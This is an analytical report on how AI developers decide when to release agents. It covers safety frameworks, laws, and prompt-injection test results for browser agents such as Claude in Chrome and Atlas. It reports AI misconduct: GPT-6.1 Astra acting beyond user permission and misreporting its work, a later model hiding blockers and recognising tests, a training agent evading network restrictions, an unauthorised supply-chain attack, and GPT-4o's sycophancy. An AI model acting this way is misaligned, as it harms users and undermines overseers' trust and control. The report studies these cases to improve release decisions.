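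OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, much of which dates back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it moves to outside customers. The company mentions holding back GPT-6.1 Astra as one result of its stricter approach. The post says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations, which leaves open who chooses the ones it reviews.

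ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, will assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Depending on the assessment, they may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The announcement promises public reports but doesn't mention any power to stop a release. The reports could still influence a release decision, particularly if the evaluators can publish unwelcome findings without OpenAI's permission.

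The other companies also leave the decision with management. Anthropic's policy has included a Responsible Scaling Officer since its first version. Under version 2, the chief executive and this officer jointly judged whether safeguards were adequate. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework assigned the judgement to a corporate governance body, and Microsoft's assigned it to executive officers or their delegates.

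### When a rival releases first

OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable protection. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The reasoning is that extra protection may achieve little once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can use whichever model is easiest to misuse. But if several developers had the same rule, each could lower its standard to just above the weakest, and a later release could start the process again. Each step might seem too small to increase the overall risk meaningfully.

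A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decision less visibly. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The framework doesn't attach the same conditions, such as a public acknowledgement, to this part of the group's judgement.

Anthropic's current policy has an appendix of commitments about competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, after the February rewrite, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Outsiders can't rely on such a pause, because it is optional.

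Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Microsoft's 2025 framework allowed the company to consider how much a model adds to what people can already do with available tools, including open-weight models.

This reasoning doesn't carry over well to hijacking. A person who wants to misuse a model can choose any model on the market, so the weakest one matters to everybody. But hijacking harms people through the particular assistant they use, so a competitor's release of a vulnerable email assistant doesn't make a company's own vulnerable assistant any safer for its customers. A product security gate therefore shouldn't have a competitor clause.

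### How far the frameworks specify proof

The most detailed independent assessment comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

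The researchers wanted each framework to pair a measure of danger with a measure of protection. For the email assistant, the company might require that if the model obeys more than 1% of injected messages, the mail server must stop at least 99.9% of the resulting leaks. If the server fell short, the company would not release the assistant. Outsiders could then check whether the company had kept its promise.

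The frameworks mostly lacked this kind of precision. Companies tended to promise to develop protections without specifying them in advance, and used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues also found that it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

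OpenAI's framework describes a sensible procedure, but outsiders can't tell from it what attack success rate would stop a release. For each safeguard, OpenAI says it will choose a measure of effectiveness and a threshold the safeguard must reach. It lists possible evidence, including the resources red-teamers need to succeed and how quickly the company patches a known attack, but it gives no numbers and describes the list as illustrative.

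One real improvement in the same document is that OpenAI dropped what it called the "flawed approach" of repeating the capability tests on the protected model to test its safeguards. A protected model may refuse the standard questions but still answer someone who knows how to get around the refusal, so refusing those questions is weak evidence that the safeguards will stop determined attackers.

The scores need some caution. Stelling and colleagues measured whether a document contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. A company with strong practices and a vague document would score badly. The scoring also involves judgement, and the criteria come from a risk framework whose lead author is one of the assessors. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published new documents, so the individual scores are out of date.

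The comparison between companies is harder to dismiss. A company that adopted every best practice found in the group would have scored 54%, three times the median. On governance, it would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%. At least one competitor had already made each of these stronger commitments, which weakens the excuse that they are impossible in such a young industry but doesn't prove that one company could easily adopt them all.

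In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It regards full safety cases as a goal and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. If release also required a safety case, the developer would have to explain why an attack can't cause serious harm, whereas at present a clean test may be enough.

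### Companies that use someone else's model

Many companies that release an agent didn't build its model. They choose the instructions, connect the tools and grant the permissions, and the model's supplier can't test combinations it has never seen. A model that resists prompt injections in the supplier's browser test might still follow one that tells it to forward a personnel file from a customer's mail system.

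The company can usually rely on the supplier for tests of extreme capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, because few customers have the expertise to repeat them. This stops being reasonable if the company retrains the model or removes its safeguards. It should repeat every test whose result depends on its own set-up:

- fixed and adaptive prompt injection attacks against the complete agent
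- attempts to get around the company's own controls, such as the rule in the mail server
- ordinary tasks with the controls switched on
- all of these again whenever the supplier changes the model.

The amount of testing can vary with the danger. Microsoft contrasts an internal agent that answers common questions from a fixed set of documents with a customer-facing agent that can make financial transactions. The internal agent may need only a basic scan, but the company releasing it should check who can edit the documents, because an agent that reads text from strangers belongs in a higher-risk category.

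The supplier's published reports are a useful start for a customer. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for deployment, though it may redact or summarise them. These reports mainly concern severe harm. A customer who wants to know about hijacking should ask for the prompt injection results, along with the number of attempts, what the attackers knew and which safeguards were active.

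The contract should give the customer either a fixed model version or notice before the model changes, and a prompt warning if the supplier learns of an exploit that affects the customer's agent. OpenAI's legal framework commits it to consider updating the reports on its most capable models every six months, which is far too slow for such a warning. The contract should also give the customer written permission to attack the model, since the supplier's monitoring may otherwise ban the account in the middle of a test. OpenAI had to disable its bans for the British government's testers for this reason.

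A small customer may have no power to negotiate, but it can still choose a different supplier, or give the agent fewer permissions and put the controls in software the customer runs itself. A promise of compensation is a poor substitute for these precautions when the harm is irreversible.

### What the law requires

The laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them. None of the laws described here bars a release solely because the agent failed an adversarial test.

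The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating the tests themselves. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce that risk. They can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, under which they give their safety framework to the EU's AI Office. The law requires them to deal with the risks they find, but it sets no attack success rate at which they must stop a release. The European Commission can still request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model after a serious failure.

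The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Once these rules apply, such a system must have an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity before it goes on the market. A repeatable exploit could then be a legal obstacle to release, because it may show the system doesn't meet this requirement. A general email assistant probably wouldn't be high-risk, but one that sorts job applications might be.

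California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. A developer that voluntarily promises not to release models above a certain level of risk may therefore be fined if it breaks that promise.

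This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. It is much easier to catch a company breaking a rule like "we will not release a model if more than 1% of attacks succeed" than breaking a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. The fine is also small compared with the cost of delay. In the earlier example of a million users who each gain $5 a month, a one-month delay costs $5 million in lost benefits, and the largest developers have far more at stake.

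New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, which emphasizes published frameworks and incident reports. GovAI observes that the developers' own frameworks were a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. This may explain why the laws also focus on catastrophe.

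Courts may soon play a larger role. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The allegations concern what OpenAI's agents did during the company's own work more than attacks on its customers.

For the leaked personnel file, older laws probably matter more than any of these. The EU's data protection law, for example, requires organisations to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but a company would find it hard to argue that its security was appropriate if it released the email assistant after its own testers had repeatedly made it leak such files. A regulator would ask for the testers' register among the first documents.

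## Releases that were held back, narrowed or allowed

Developers seldom publish the test result that would stop a release, so outsiders must infer how they decide from the few cases developers have explained publicly. Anthropic limited a browser agent to 1,000 people because of its test results. OpenAI released a similar agent to paying subscribers while admitting that prompt injection was unsolved. OpenAI later shelved a new model that did badly in internal tests of its behaviour. It had earlier released and then withdrawn a chatbot update that some of its testers had doubted.

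### Claude for Chrome

In August 2025, Anthropic was preparing to release Claude for Chrome (now Claude in Chrome), an agent that can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in the user's browser. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reports a test of 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email apparently from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and the agent deleted the user's mail without asking first. With the new safeguards, it recognised the same email as likely phishing.

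Anthropic ran all these tests with the agent acting without waiting for approval, so 11.2% may overstate the risk to users who kept the confirmation prompts. In a separate test of four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields invisible to people, the safeguards cut the attack success rate from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic still said it had to fix some vulnerabilities before a general release and wanted to get the rates "much closer to zero".

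The company began with 1,000 subscribers to Max, its plan for heavy users. It asked for volunteers who were comfortable with the agent acting for them and whose set-ups were not safety-critical or sensitive. It blocked the agent from some types of website, including financial services, and advised users to avoid sites with legal or medical information. This comes close to a pilot with informed volunteers, though their inboxes presumably also contained messages from people who had not volunteered.

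Anthropic then widened access in stages.

| Date | Who could use the agent | Test | Attack success rate with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Adaptive automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 1.4% with Claude Opus 4.5 |
| December 2025 | All paying subscribers, in beta | No new figure in the announcement | n/a |
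| 2026 | All paying subscribers, general release | New attacks from professional red-teamers | 0% with Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, 0.3% with Claude Fable 5 |

Anthropic changed the test between the figures in the last column, so they can't be read as a steady fall. The November figure, from Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, comes from an attacker that tries and combines many known techniques, and it counts only the attacks that the model encountered. Anthropic also ran the original August version against this attacker, which gives much better evidence of progress than comparing 1.4% with 11.2%. The company still described a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk.

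By 2026, no attack in Anthropic's older evaluation succeeded against its newest models, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that the company therefore replaced that evaluation with a harder one. That made sense, because a test that every model passes can't show which is more secure. Anthropic also had to replace the model that had graded the November results, and it began letting the tested models reason before acting.

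On the new test, attacks that reached the older Opus 4.5 succeeded 16.7% of the time with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, compared with 17.6% without safeguards. In the November test, safeguards had cut the rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. The safeguards probably caught the kinds of attack that Anthropic already knew about and did little against the new ones. The changed settings may explain part of the gap, but the 1.4% rate was evidently a poor predictor of how the agent would handle better attackers.

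Newer models did much better on the same test. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Anthropic then added a detector that scans web content for injections and a classifier that checks each action against the user's request. With both in place, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and the few that worked on Fable 5 were all low severity. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks, which readers would need to apply the rule of three. It also doesn't say whether the attackers could revise their messages after seeing how the new safeguards responded.

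Some of the expansions also changed what the agent could do. In December, Anthropic connected it to Claude Code, which could then read a page's error messages. With the general release, the agent by default stopped asking the user to approve each step, because the classifier now approves each one instead. The product's security therefore depends more on that classifier than it did during the pilot.

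Outsiders found problems that none of these rates measured. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, an analysis written after the December expansion, warns that the agent is always logged in to the user's accounts and can run code on any page. In one trial, the user approved a plan to summarise a page, and the agent also visited Wikipedia, which wasn't in the plan. The visit was harmless, but approving a plan protects users only if the agent can't go beyond it. Zenity Labs is the research group of a company that sells security products, and its analysis doesn't demonstrate a complete attack.

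The flaw Manifold Security found, described earlier, was more serious. It was in the software around the model, so testing whether the model obeys malicious web pages would have missed it.

Willison thought that 11.2% was far too high for any release. Limiting the pilot to 1,000 people reduced the possible harm while the defences were weakest, but Anthropic never said what rate would be low enough for the next stage. The later 16.7% figure also suggests that a numerical pass mark in November would have been only as reliable as the attacks used in the test.

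### OpenAI's Atlas browser

OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with a built-in ChatGPT agent, in October 2025. Its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, described thousands of hours of red-teaming and warned that the safeguards would not stop every attack, but gave no attack success rate. Soon after the launch, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, publicly called prompt injection an unsolved problem.

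OpenAI nevertheless offered the agent as a preview to paying subscribers instead of starting with a small group. It barred the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files or installing extensions. On certain sensitive sites, such as bank sites, the agent paused to make sure the user was watching. Users could also keep the agent logged out of their accounts.

ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers* reports that OpenAI later advised users to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully, and give specific instructions instead of telling the agent to review their email and take whatever action is needed.

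Staying logged out is the strongest of these protections because it prevents a hijacked agent from opening the user's inbox and leaking its contents. It also prevents the agent from doing anything useful with the inbox. The advice to give specific instructions is consistent with the finding by Ma and colleagues that open-ended requests are easier to hijack, but people often want an agent so that they don't have to spell everything out. All three measures leave much of the work to users, who may not understand the danger.

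Researchers reported several serious flaws within days, according to ITPro, including a prompt injection technique. The demonstrations that followed the launch included the Google Doc attack described earlier. Analysts at the research company Gartner advised businesses to ban AI browsers. The retrained version of the agent, also described earlier, followed in December.

The researchers showed that the agent was vulnerable, not that criminals had harmed its users. The public launch may also have brought OpenAI reports that it would otherwise have received much later, but the company could have invited the same researchers to attack a smaller release first.

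OpenAI openly acknowledged the general problem, which is better than claiming to have solved it. But its warning that some attacks would succeed would have been just as true at a success rate of 1% as at 50%, and a customer deciding whether to connect a work email account needed a rough idea of the rate. Anthropic's pilot users at least had a success rate to consider, though it was alarming.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

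OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex, but dropped the plan because of internal tests of the model's behaviour. In those tests, the model did things its user hadn't authorised while trying to complete the user's own task. The tests were not attacks by outsiders, and the model was not obeying a stranger.

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, the model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex work but worse at staying within the user's limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. NDTV Profit adds that the model sometimes did not accurately report what it had done, and that OpenAI found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model.

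Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved on "laziness", its tendency to give up when a task became hard. A model trained to work around obstacles may also learn to treat a permission rule as another obstacle. Jain described this as a trade-off, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. This makes the release decision harder, because the same training may have produced both changes.

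These failures would also matter for a security gate. If an email assistant sends a personnel file to the wrong person while trying to help, the file has left the company, just as it would have if a stranger had asked for it. Inaccurate reports make the damage harder to limit because the user may not learn that anything happened. Controls that rely on the assistant to ask first or to report accurately afterwards are also less useful with such a model.

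OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It planned to keep the base model, investigate the cause of the failures and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour (Engadget, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*).

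In another incident that month, on September 20, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, after which OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models. OpenAI said that the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The pause in training and other work is therefore not evidence of what Astra did in its release tests.

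The shelving delayed OpenAI's next model by only weeks. OpenAI released that model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, seven weeks after announcing the shelving. The company had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Thezvi's newsletter review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, in most alignment tests (tests of whether a model acts as its developer and users intend). But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", which is not listed in the contents of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI seems to have started publishing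 a separate measure of something close to this problem, which is useful even though the result was disappointing.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi argues that similar scores may mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests may mislead more as models get better at recognising them. The published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much GPT-6.2 improved on the model OpenAI shelved.

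OpenAI showed that it would give up a planned launch because of unauthorised actions and inaccurate reports, without waiting for a customer to suffer a loss. It is much less clear whether OpenAI then applied the same standard to GPT-6.2 Astra. Jain publicly named the areas in which the earlier model fell short, but not the scores it needed.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o after giving favourable measurements more weight than testers' doubts. It explained the decision a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. That account makes the case useful here, although the update involved a chat model rather than an agent and nobody attacked it.

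Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of users on the old one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style and had not specifically identified sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which OpenAI had no release test for.

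OpenAI released the update after deciding that a few people's negative impressions should not outweigh the favourable results. It later called the release "the wrong call". The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Within days, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem, then restored the previous version over about 24 hours.

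OpenAI thinks the problem came from a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test may have given no warning for a similar reason. If people tend to like flattery, asking whether they like the new model will not reveal that it flatters them too much. None of OpenAI's many other measurements tracked excessive flattery either.

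Blocking every release that makes a tester uneasy would be excessive. A reasonable response would have been to delay for a few days, ask the testers for examples, and compare how the old and new versions answered the same questions. For instance, testers could have given both versions a bad plan and recorded how often each praised it. The person deciding could then have weighed those results, rather than a vague doubt, against the A/B test.

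OpenAI afterwards promised to consider problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise, but doesn't prove that the experience of 2025 led to the decision. The 2025 withdrawal was quick because OpenAI hosted the model and still had an acceptable earlier version, but it could not undo any advice that users had already followed.

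### Whether anyone could have checked the decision

The cases differ in their dangers and in the developers' choices, but none had a public numerical pass mark beforehand.

| Release | What the developer had said about a pass mark | Main evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome | No number, only that rates should be much closer to zero before wider release | Attack success rates | Start with 1,000 users, then widen |
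| Atlas | No pass mark announced | Red-teaming, without a published success rate | Release with warnings and limits |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No public score for staying within scope or reporting honestly | Internal tests of behaviour | Shelve |
| GPT-4o update | No pass mark for sycophancy, and no release test for it | Good scores, against some testers' doubts | Release, then withdraw |

The companies may have had internal pass marks, but outsiders can't check whether a company followed its own rule or chose the rule after seeing the results. This is also true of the cautious decisions. OpenAI may have held GPT-6.1 Astra to a strict standard set months earlier, or its executives may have seen disappointing results and decided against the launch. Either would be a reasonable way to reach a good decision once, but only a standard set in advance would let anyone predict the next decision.

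A public pass mark would not always have been enough. Anthropic's agent could have passed a 2% limit in November 2025 and still failed badly against the later attacks. OpenAI could not have set a pass mark for sycophancy in GPT-4o without first thinking to test for it. If the planned tests had also been public, outsiders might have noticed what was missing.

Nearly all the evidence in these cases comes from the developers, and it is most believable where it embarrasses them. Anthropic reported that its November safeguards barely helped on the new test, and OpenAI admitted that it had overruled its testers. Both companies had little to gain from these disclosures. But even from a candid report, readers can't tell which unfavourable tests the company left out, or whether other testers would have found the same thing.

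OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which it said was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The UK AI Security Institute tested both models in simulated cybersecurity tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people will install, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in some runs GPT-6 Astra did so after being told that anything not listed was out of bounds.

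The two findings could both be true, since a model could behave better on average and much worse in the setting the institute tested. The institute used a narrow kind of task without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the models may have realised that the targets were simulated. But a customer who had read only OpenAI's summary would not have known that the newer model went out of scope over four times as often in that setting.

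Readers also can't check some of the smaller details. Anthropic's 23.6% matches 29 successes in 123 test cases, but no whole number of successes in 123 gives 11.2%. The company may have run each case several times or left some out of the second calculation. Either could be legitimate, but readers need the underlying counts to know how uncertain the improvement is.

These cases also cannot show how often developers make good release decisions. A company might cancel a dangerous product, or release one over its testers' objections, without telling the public. Even when a decision is public, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. GPT-6.1 Astra might have caused little harm if OpenAI had released it, and Atlas might have had just as many flaws after another six months of testing.

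A developer may not want to publish its full test plan, since attackers could learn from it. It could instead give the plan and the pass mark to an outside evaluator before testing begins. The evaluator could later confirm that the developer ran every planned test, left the pass mark unchanged and reported all the results. If the evaluator also chose some of the attacks, the agent would be less likely to pass only because the tests resembled its training data.
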